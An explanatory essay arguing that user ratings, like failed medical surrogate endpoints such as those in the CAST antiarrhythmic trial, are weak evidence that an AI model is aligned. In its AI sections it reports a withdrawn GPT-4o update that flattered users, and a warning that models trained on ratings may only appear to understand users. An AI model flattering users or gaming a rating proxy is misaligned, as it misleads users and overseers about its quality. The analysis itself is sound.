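# Failed surrogate endpoints in medicine and the use of user ratings as evidence of AI alignment

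## Surrogate endpoints, user ratings and the argument that connects them

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that medical researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because that outcome takes too long or costs too much to observe. Blood pressure is often used in place of strokes, and tumor shrinkage in place of survival. Surrogates have helped many useful drugs reach patients sooner, but some have badly misled doctors. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) describes drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but tripled the death rate in a trial known as CAST.

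Companies that build AI assistants have a similar difficulty finding out whether a new version of a model serves people well, because the effects may take months to show and are hard to measure. They do have plenty of data on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, a preference for one answer over another, or a return visit the next day. Some developers treat good reactions as a sign that a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people intend and does not work against their interests. Medical researchers have spent decades working out when a stand-in measure can be trusted in this way.

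### Outcomes, biomarkers and surrogates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) define these terms in a shared glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives. A biomarker, such as cholesterol level, is a characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal bodily process, a disease or a response to treatment, and is not itself a measure of a clinical outcome. A risk factor is associated with a higher chance of future illness. A surrogate endpoint substitutes for a clinical outcome in a trial because it is expected to predict benefit or harm.

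One measurement can be several of these things at once. Blood pressure is a biomarker, and trials use it as a surrogate because it is a risk factor for heart attacks and strokes. EUPATI's *Surrogate endpoint*, a glossary entry for patients, notes that the pressure itself might not matter to a patient. Calling blood pressure a risk factor means claiming that people with higher pressure have more strokes, while calling it a surrogate means claiming that an intervention, such as a drug that lowers the pressure, will prevent strokes. Gray hair, for example, predicts death within ten years fairly well, but dyeing it does not reduce the risk of death.

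Evidence about interventions comes mainly from randomized trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. The two groups differ at the outset only by luck, so a later difference between them reflects either the treatment or chance. Researchers often express the result as a relative risk, which is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. If 30 of 1,000 treated patients die and 40 of 1,000 untreated patients die, the relative risk is 0.75, which means a quarter fewer deaths. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, and for a bad event such as death, a value above 1 means that the treated patients did worse.

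Researchers use surrogates partly because they allow smaller and shorter trials. In the same invented example, a gap of ten deaths among 2,000 people could easily be chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group and has to follow them until enough have died. Detecting a 5-point fall in blood pressure, when readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, takes about 140 patients in each group and perhaps a few months. Surrogates also save a lot of money. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions*, a research protocol, cites median cost estimates of up to $21.4 million for phase three trials, the large ones that normally precede approval. Sometimes the outcome is also too rare to count, or waiting for it would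 be unethical. Vaccine trials often measure antibodies for such reasons, an example given in *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research*.

Surrogates are therefore common. Of the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2012, 45% were approved on the basis of a surrogate, according to the FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, report that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main endpoint, depending on the disease and on how strictly the term is defined. One drawback they note is that a small, short trial gives little information about harms.

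According to DeMets and colleagues, a valid surrogate must correlate strongly with the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture its net effect on the outcome. Many measures meet only the first requirement. Cancer patients whose tumors shrink live longer than patients whose tumors do not, but in a review of 24 randomized trials of checkpoint inhibitors, the correlation between the effect on shrinkage and the effect on survival was a modest 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). These drugs, which release the immune system to attack tumors, can have long-term effects that an early scan misses. Chemotherapy works differently, so what oncologists learned about shrinkage from chemotherapy trials may not apply to checkpoint inhibitors. In its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the FDA likewise judges surrogates case by case, considering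 the disease, the patients and how the drug works.

### User ratings and their three uses

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models. These programs learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text, and companies then train them further to follow instructions. The Chinese outlet DoNews (December 2026) reported that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. It cited a Bloomberg story on a press briefing by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

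User ratings are the explicit judgments people leave: thumbs up or down, choices between two answers side by side, and satisfaction scores. Retention measures behavior, specifically whether a person keeps coming back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, counted users as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day of use. Most people leave no rating. About 0.1% of the messages sent by Meta's assistant received the heart emoji that the Meta team calls a Love Reaction.

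Developers use ratings as a reward in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's method. The team hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then trained a second program, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives every response a score. If two scores differ by d, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a gap of 0 means even odds and a gap of 1 means a 73% probability. The team then adjusted the language model over many rounds to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

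Han and colleagues objected that contractors' judgments may not match what ordinary users want, and trained a reward model on Love Reactions instead. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

Companies also use ratings to test new versions of a product before launch. In an A/B test, which is in effect a randomized trial, a company gives some users, chosen at random, the new version while the others keep the old one. Quick measures are used for the same reason as in medicine. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, writes that proxy metrics make such experiments faster and more precise, and that experimenters often choose them with unobserved long-term outcomes in mind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns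 among the things the company compares. Good results of this kind were the deciding factor in launching an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

Meta's team moved the test to before release, using a reward model's score as a surrogate for user ratings, which are themselves a surrogate. Across ten versions of the assistant, the average score from the Love reward model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the Love Reactions that each version later received. Han and colleagues conclude that a developer can use this score, together with other tests, to block a bad release before any user sees the model.

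Finally, researchers use user ratings as evidence that a model is aligned. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its users and developers intend and does not work against people's interests. Ouyang and colleagues adopted a well-known definition of an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Their main metric was how often their contractors preferred the new model's outputs. The contractors preferred the largest model's outputs to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Han and colleagues also present their method as a way of aligning models to users and report a 28% rise in Love Reactions as a success, but they say that they do not directly capture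 users' true satisfaction.

### The argument in premises

With a model update in the place of the treatment, ratings in the place of the surrogate and alignment in the place of the outcome, the medical experience yields this argument:

1. Measures that predicted an outcome have failed when people chose treatments to move those measures.
2. A surrogate is valid only if effects on it predict effects on the outcome, for the kind of treatment in question.
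3. Developers sometimes use user ratings as a surrogate for alignment.
4. Nobody has shown that user ratings meet the condition in premise 2.
5. So good ratings alone are weak evidence of alignment.

Premise 1 is well documented, but how strongly it supports the argument is debatable, because a list of failures doesn't show how often surrogates fail. The FDA warns that even validated surrogates have given misleading results in new settings, but on the same page it says many trials have confirmed blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke.

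Statisticians broadly accept the idea behind premise 2 but disagree about its exact form. The statistician Ross Prentice published the strictest version in 1989. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, a review of cancer research, considers that version sound but impractical for most trials. Regulators and health services often accept much weaker evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* covers 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Of the 37 surrogates in those appraisals, 11 had support from randomized trials, 7 from observational studies and 12 from clinical opinion, while 7 had no supporting evidence. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that only one of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs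 found a strong correlation between surrogate and survival. An AI developer could fairly ask why ratings should meet a standard that medicine often waives, but the memo concludes that regulators should apply the standard more consistently.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that the condition suits software too. A company that wants to release changes based on an offline test needs to know that the test's results for past changes predicted how those changes affected users. Agreement between the test and human judges does not establish this. But the outcomes he has in mind are product metrics such as engagement, revenue or the share of support requests resolved, and several of these closely resemble the measures whose validity is in doubt here.

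There are two objections to premise 3. The first is that hardly any developers rely on ratings alone. OpenAI runs safety evaluations and expert checks alongside its A/B tests, and Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness and toxicity separately. The second, more fundamental objection is that ratings may not be surrogates at all. In medicine, a patient's own report of pain counts as a measure of the outcome because nobody else can feel it. If alignment means giving users what they want, a rating may likewise measure the outcome directly. The reply is that people are much better at judging whether an answer pleased them than whether it was true or did them good.

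Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Some evidence supports using ratings. The model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on human preferences gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a standard test. On tasks where it should have used only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on preferences therefore also improved qualities that the reward model did not score directly. However, the raters were screened contractors with written instructions to weigh truthfulness and harm, which a user who taps a heart may not do. In Meta's experiment, the version with the 28% gain in Love Reactions lost 16% on the helpfulness score, while a milder version gained 9.7% and lost 4%. Helpfulness scores are themselves predictions of what annotators would prefer, so this result compares two surrogates without measuring the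 outcome.

Researchers who build such measures have voiced the same doubt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, calls it "perilous" to judge a model by the same group of people whose ratings trained it. A good result shows that the training fitted the ratings, but not whether the ratings capture what matters. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire on whether a system seems to understand and share the user's values, and cautions that a system trained to raise its score may learn only to appear understanding. These are reasons to suspect that ratings mislead, but they do not show that ratings do. Premise 4 is a negative claim, so a single good study could overturn it.

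Someone who accepts all four premises can still dispute the word "weak" in the conclusion, because a link may exist even if it hasn't been proven. As OpenAI observes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a measure can be informative without predicting the effect of every change. How informative it is probably depends on how heavily the developer optimized the model for it in training.

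## The CAST trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats

The best-known support for premise 1 comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In 1987, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began enrolling heart attack survivors to find out whether drugs already widely prescribed for irregular heartbeats saved lives.

### The case for suppressing extra beats

An extra beat, or ventricular premature beat, is a contraction of the heart's lower chambers that comes too early. Many heart attack survivors have them, often without noticing. According to the trial's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably from an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note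 in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that survivors with more than ten extra beats an hour had a fourfold higher death rate. Arrhythmias also predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped.

Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, were good at suppressing extra heartbeats. In the NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Mike Lauer describes how doctors reasoned that because extra beats were linked to a higher risk of sudden death, drugs that suppressed them should prevent it. This was a reasonable guess, because a badly timed extra beat can set off a fatal arrhythmia. The surrogate therefore seemed to be one of the causes of sudden death.

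The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial's first results came out in April 1989. The FDA had approved the drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but many cardiologists also treated patients without symptoms. In a survey before the results, about half of the cardiologists who responded said they gave antiarrhythmic drugs to patients like those in CAST. However, only a quarter of the doctors in the sample replied, and their usual first choice was a beta-blocker, an older type of drug that reduces adrenaline's effect on the heart.

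A 1983 systematic review of the existing trials found no survival benefit from the drugs, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. Only beta-blockers had reduced deaths, and they have many other effects on the heart. Supporters of suppressing extra beats could reply that the older trials were small, had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and may have used the wrong drugs or doses. These criticisms were fair and justified a better trial. But Lauer writes that many doctors thought such a trial would be unethical because it seemed so obvious that the drugs worked. On that view, doctors would knowingly be leaving patients in the placebo group at risk of sudden death.

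### A trial of patients who had already responded

The institute began with a pilot study in 1982, which compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. By 1986 the researchers knew that they could recruit patients, adjust doses using portable heart monitors and keep people on their pills, but the study was too small to show whether the drugs affected survival. With five groups of about 100 patients each, even the large difference in mortality later seen in CAST would have meant roughly eight deaths in a drug group and three in the placebo group, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

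For the full trial, 27 clinical centers looked for people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. In the first stage, titration, doctors tried the drugs at different doses to find a drug and dose that worked for each patient. Everyone knew which drug the patient was taking. A drug counted as working if it cut extra beats by 80%, or short runs of rapid beats by 90%, according to Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*.

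By March 30, 1989, 2,309 patients had entered titration, and in 1,727 of them (75%) one of three drugs had suppressed the extra beats. The third drug, moricizine, was still experimental. The investigators randomly assigned the 1,727 patients to stay on the drug that had worked or switch to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

The drugs had therefore already suppressed the irregular heartbeats of every patient in the main comparison. This made the test as favorable as possible to the hypothesis that suppression prevents deaths, because the investigators had set aside patients whom the drugs didn't help or who couldn't tolerate them. An equivalent AI experiment would test only updates that had already raised user ratings, giving them to a random half of users and tracking how all users' interests were affected over the next year.

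The comparison with placebo also excluded any deaths the drugs caused during titration, because all patients took an active drug in those first days.

### The results

The institute's safety board reviewed the data on April 11, 1989, and found that far more patients had died on encainide and flecainide than on placebo. The institute stopped both drugs that month. *Preliminary report* (1989) gave the figures in August, and Echt and colleagues published the final count in 1991.

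| Encainide or flecainide, average follow-up 10 months | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the 1989 report, the relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), somewhat less than the tripling that DeMets and colleagues mention. For arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, the relative risk was 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5). The death rate was 7.67% with the drugs and 3.03% with placebo, a difference of 4.64 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from one in 43 to one in 14. Even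 one in 43 would be unacceptable in a drug for people who mostly felt well.

In the final count, arrhythmias killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly a new heart attack that left the heart unable to pump enough blood, killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 and 5. So the extra deaths on the drugs all came from heart problems, including some other than arrhythmia.

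Moricizine had shown no clear harm by 1989, so the investigators continued testing it in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Greene, Roden and colleagues, 1992) describes the changes to the protocol. The new trial enrolled patients with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks, who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias and so had more to gain. It also allowed higher doses and included a control group during the first two weeks on the drug, which the original trial had lacked.

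In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. Among patients who went on to long-term treatment, there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators stopped the trial in August 1991 because of the early deaths and because they saw less than an 8% chance of finding a survival benefit by continuing. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) quotes their conclusion that using moricizine in this way was "not only ineffective but also harmful." However, the evidence of harm comes from 20 deaths and cardiac arrests in the first two weeks.

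Epstein and colleagues reported in *Mortality Following Ventricular Arrhythmia Suppression by Encainide, Flecainide, and Moricizine After Myocardial Infarction* (1993) that 90% of patients given one of the three drugs were alive a year after randomization, compared with 95% of those given placebo.

### Why doctors had not noticed

A doctor could easily miss that a drug was killing one in 22 patients within ten months. A doctor who treated 20 such patients would have expected about 1.5 deaths with the drug and 0.6 without it, and had a one-in-five chance of seeing no deaths at all. The deaths that did occur looked like the result of the disease, because heart attack survivors were known to die suddenly, which was why they were being treated.

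The overall death rate on the drugs didn't look suspicious either. It was 7.7% in ten months, or about 9% a year, within the 8 to 15% that doctors expected after a heart attack. Surprisingly few patients died on placebo, only 3.9% in the first year. Without a placebo group, nobody could have known that these patients would have done so well untreated.

They did well partly because the investigators had selected people whose extra beats were easy to suppress, and such people tend to live longer anyway. A later analysis of both trials compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, or 34% fewer after adjustment for differences such as earlier heart failure. A good response to the drug was partly a sign of a healthier heart, but a doctor who saw these patients outlive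 the others would naturally credit the drug. The trial's statisticians called this the healthy responder phenomenon.

In *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) give figures that help separate patients' response to the drugs from the drugs' effect on survival. They looked at 318 patients who survived titration but never entered the randomized comparison, most of them because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats or had caused side effects. Of these patients, 8.5% died or were revived after a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of those who had responded to the drugs and then received placebo. The placebo group did better without taking any drug, and the gap disappeared once the researchers matched patients on how sick they had been at the start.

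Suppose a clinic had compared patients who responded to encainide or flecainide and stayed on it with patients who did not respond. Going by the CAST figures, about 8% of the first group would have died, and about 8.5% of the second would have died or had a cardiac arrest. The two measures differ slightly, but the clinic would probably have concluded that the drugs were harmless or mildly helpful. The responders' lower underlying risk would have hidden most of the harm. A similar comparison could mislead an AI company. If users who rate an assistant highly are doing better than users who don't, they may have had easier problems to begin with.

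Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the companies' larger databases also gave no indication of the danger, though they covered more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs. Doctors knew that such drugs could provoke arrhythmias, but they considered the risk low in patients like these. The extra deaths in CAST were spread over the whole follow-up. There were also few warnings short of death, since fainting, heart failure and nonfatal arrhythmias were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo.

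### How the drugs may have killed

The trial assigned patients to the drugs at random, so the drugs clearly caused the excess deaths, but how they did so is less certain. The leading explanation involves ischemia, a shortage of blood in part of the heart muscle, which can happen when an artery narrows or closes.

Encainide and flecainide slow the heart's electrical signal by blocking sodium channels, the pores that let the signal pass from one stretch of muscle to the next. The slowing is fairly even in healthy muscle, but it can be much greater in muscle that is short of blood, so that the signal dies out in one strip of tissue while still travelling through the strip beside it. The signal may then re-enter the first strip from the far end and start to circle. This circuit can break up into ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver and pump no blood. If this account is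 right, the drugs suppressed extra beats under ordinary conditions but made the heart more prone to fibrillation when an artery closed.

Greenberg and colleagues found support in the CAST data for the idea that the drugs turned cardiac events that patients would have survived into deaths. They counted each patient's first event, whether a sudden death, a cardiac arrest, or a nonfatal event that they took to be ischemic (a new heart attack or new or worsening chest pain). The totals were almost the same, 131 in the drug group and 129 in the placebo group, so the drugs did not seem to cause more events. But 55 of the events in the drug group were fatal (42%), compared with 17 in the placebo group (13%).

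Other findings point the same way. *Interaction of baseline characteristics with the hazard of encainide, flecainide, and moricizine* (Anderson, Platia and colleagues, 1994) reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 7.9 after a non-Q-wave heart attack, a type that often leaves living muscle with a poor blood supply, and by 1.8 after a Q-wave heart attack. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, describes experiments in which the drug provoked arrhythmias at ordinary treatment concentrations in dogs with acute ischemia, but only at concentrations about twenty times higher in dogs with healed heart attacks.

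There are still good reasons for caution. Greenberg and colleagues assumed that the sudden deaths were ischemic, which is part of what they wanted to show. Anderson and colleagues compared many subgroups, and comparisons like these produce some striking differences by chance. Another analysis of the same trial, *Time to arrhythmic, ischemic, and heart failure events* (1995), found that the excess deaths were as likely to follow an episode of heart failure as an ischemic event, and could not identify any specific mechanism. In *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Packer, Munger and colleagues (1997) noted that animal studies of flecainide had reliably produced fairly stable arrhythmias, but not always the malignant kind that would explain the deaths. They suggested that adrenaline plays a part, since it reversed the drug's effect in normal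 tissue and strengthened it in damaged tissue.

Ischemia is therefore a plausible explanation with decent support, but it is not established. The institute did not need to settle the question before it stopped the drugs, because the death counts were sufficient reason to stop them.

### What the trial left open

CAST's results apply to people who have had a heart attack and whose arrhythmias cause few or no symptoms. The *Preliminary report* states that their relevance to other patients was unknown, and the FDA continued to allow both drugs for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias. Guidelines later warned against flecainide and related drugs in many other kinds of heart disease. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, argues that this went beyond the evidence. Only 19% of the CAST patients had had a procedure to open a blocked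 artery from the inside and another 19% had had bypass surgery, so many may have had more untreated ischemia than patients have today. If ischemia made the drugs deadly, they may be less dangerous for today's patients, but new trials would have to show that they are safe.

The trial also did not measure how many people the drugs killed in ordinary practice. The writer Thomas Moore alleged in his book *Deadly Medicine* that the deaths were comparable in number to those in a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997), set out to test his claim by comparing national death rates from coronary disease with sales of the drugs. The figures above allow a crude estimate. If all 200,000 users had faced the same excess risk as the CAST patients, the drugs would have killed about 9,300 of them within ten months. The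 true number could be well above or below that, since many users had other conditions and the number of users changed over time. It would also be hard to check against national statistics, because more than 400,000 Americans a year died suddenly of coronary disease, and 9,300 further deaths would have raised the total by only about 2%.

CAST does not show that suppressing extra beats is harmful in itself. The drugs also had some other effect on the heart, and the death counts reflect both effects. Suppression may have brought a small benefit that the harm outweighed, or it may have made no difference. Later experience suggests that suppression is at least unnecessary for saving lives. Beta-blockers prolong life after a heart attack, and Maloney notes that this seems unrelated to any effect on extra beats. Trials have also shown that implantable defibrillators save lives, although they do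 not suppress extra beats but deliver a shock when a deadly arrhythmia begins.

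## Other surrogates that failed and some that held up

Later trials in heart disease and cancer make it unlikely that CAST's result was an exception, even though CAST tested only a few drugs against one kind of arrhythmia. Conversely, in at least one trial, a treatment protected patients while the expected marker hardly changed. But doctors have relied on some surrogates for decades with good results, and premise 1 looks different once these are considered too.

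### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles. People with more cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles tend to have fewer heart attacks, while people with more in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles tend to have more. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that transfers cholesterol out of HDL particles. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) traces this approach to the discovery of people in Japan with extremely high HDL caused by an inherited CETP deficiency.

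The main trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported that after a year HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%. Both changes were expected to help, but major cardiovascular events were more frequent with torcetrapib (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44), and so were deaths (1.58, 1.14 to 2.19). A hazard ratio is similar to a relative risk but also accounts for when events happen. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 after an interim count that MDedge gives as 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it.

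The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) lists 49 cardiovascular deaths with torcetrapib and 35 without it, and 40 deaths from other causes with the drug and 20 without it. According to Rader, cancer killed 24 patients on torcetrapib and 14 on placebo, and infections killed 9 on torcetrapib and none on placebo. Cholesterol readings gave no reason to expect the deaths from cancer and infection. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which makes the body retain salt. Rader thought these side effects probably explained part of the cardiovascular harm, but Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

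Rader also describes as tantalizing the finding that, among patients on torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose most had fewer cardiovascular events. This doesn't show that raising HDL helped them, because they may have been healthier to begin with, like the responders in CAST, or may have taken their pills more regularly.

Rader argued that it was too early to give up on CETP inhibitors because of one flawed molecule. Companies then tested three more CETP inhibitors in large trials. Schwartz and colleagues published the dalcetrapib results in 2012. In 2017, Lincoff and colleagues reported on evacetrapib, and the REVEAL Collaborative Group reported on anacetrapib.

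| Drug | Patients | Rise in HDL | Hazard or rate ratio for cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | 72% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | 31 to 40% | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | 133% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | 104% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

The trials defined events slightly differently, but the size of the HDL rise was clearly a poor predictor of the result. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL without reducing events. Anacetrapib prevented some events, about as many as one would expect from how much it lowered other cholesterol. So Rader was probably right that much of the harm was specific to torcetrapib, but HDL was a poor surrogate for the other drugs too.

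### Venetoclax and time without progression

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow. Researchers often judge drugs for it by progression-free survival, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. Venetoclax, a drug approved for other diseases, looked excellent on this measure. In the BELLINI trial, 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted earlier treatment took two standard drugs, and two-thirds of them, chosen at random, also took venetoclax.

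When the FDA (2019) analyzed the interim data, the median time without progression was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo (hazard ratio 0.63, 0.44 to 0.90). The cancer responded to treatment in 82% of patients on venetoclax and 68% on placebo. But 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of 97 on placebo (11%), a hazard ratio for death of 2.03 (1.04 to 3.94). The agency halted enrollment that March.

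Infections seem to account for much of the difference. The ASCO Post's *Addition of Venetoclax to Bortezomib/Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma* reports eight fatal infections with venetoclax and none with placebo. Serious infections were about equally common in the two groups (28% and 27%), so counting them would not have revealed the problem. Progression-free survival did not reveal it either, even though it includes deaths. Many more patients get worse than die in the first year or two, so the delay in progression outweighed the early deaths.

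The longer follow-up is less alarming. *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a median follow-up of almost four years. By then, 40% of the venetoclax group and 37% of the placebo group had died, according to *Venetoclax Combo Achieves Mixed Results in Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma* (Cortese, 2025). The hazard ratio had dropped to 1.19 (0.80 to 1.77), which is compatible with either serious harm or a modest benefit. The excess deaths came early, since subtracting the interim deaths from these totals suggests that about 24% of the remaining venetoclax patients died later, compared with about 29% of the remaining placebo patients.

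In BELLINI, patients on venetoclax went twice as long without progression but did not live measurably longer. It would now be wrong to cite the trial as proof that venetoclax doubles the death rate in myeloma. Kumar and colleagues advise against the drug for the general population of such patients.

They see more promise in patients whose cancer cells have t(11;14), an exchange between chromosomes 11 and 14. In this subgroup, the median time without progression was 36.8 months with venetoclax and 9.3 months with placebo. *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients*, a review of treatment for this subgroup, gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.61, but there were only 35 such patients and the confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 2.32. Progression-free survival may predict longer life for these patients and not for others, but it would take a larger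 trial to find out.

### Interferon gamma and a marker that missed the benefit

People with chronic granulomatous disease, a rare inherited disorder, get repeated severe infections. Their phagocytes, the white blood cells that swallow microbes, produce too little superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen that helps kill them. Ezekowitz, Dinauer and colleagues (1988), in *Partial correction of the phagocyte defect*, reported that injections of interferon gamma, a natural activator of phagocytes, partly corrected the defect in some patients. Superoxide production was therefore the obvious surrogate.

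The trial that followed, *A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991), used serious infections as its main endpoint instead. The investigators gave 128 patients, half of them under about 15, either interferon or placebo for up to a year. Serious infections occurred in 14 of the 63 patients on interferon and 30 of the 65 on placebo, a relative risk of 0.48. Including repeat infections, the interferon group had 20 serious infections and the placebo group had 56. Superoxide production did not change significantly.

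Interferon must have helped mainly in some other way. If the investigators had run a small, short trial with superoxide as the endpoint, they would probably have dropped a treatment that halves the risk of serious infection. An AI developer could likewise drop an update that corrects errors users never notice, because users would have no reason to give higher ratings.

### Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and HIV viral load

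Blood pressure has the longest record. In a 2016 *Lancet* paper, Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with about 614,000 participants. For every 10-point reduction in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, the risk of stroke was 27% lower, the risk of major cardiovascular events 20% lower and the risk of death 13% lower. The drugs in these trials work in different ways. Diuretics, for example, make the kidneys excrete salt and water, while calcium channel blockers relax the arteries.

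DeMets and colleagues accept blood pressure as a validated surrogate for trials of such drugs, but warn that its validity may not carry over to another class of drug, or even to another drug in the same class. In the ALLHAT trial, for example, reported in 2000, doxazosin brought systolic pressure to within about three points of what a standard diuretic achieved, but patients on doxazosin developed heart failure twice as often (relative risk 2.04, 1.79 to 2.32). A three-point difference could not plausibly explain that increase, and the investigators stopped the doxazosin arm of the trial.

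For LDL, the main evidence comes from the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which in 2010 combined 26 statin trials covering about 170,000 participants. Each reduction of 1 millimole per liter (39 mg/dL) led to 22% fewer major vascular events and 10% fewer deaths. The evidence no longer comes only from statins. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, an interview by Campbell (2026), Ray, who has led several trials of cholesterol drugs, says that lowering LDL through five pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease.

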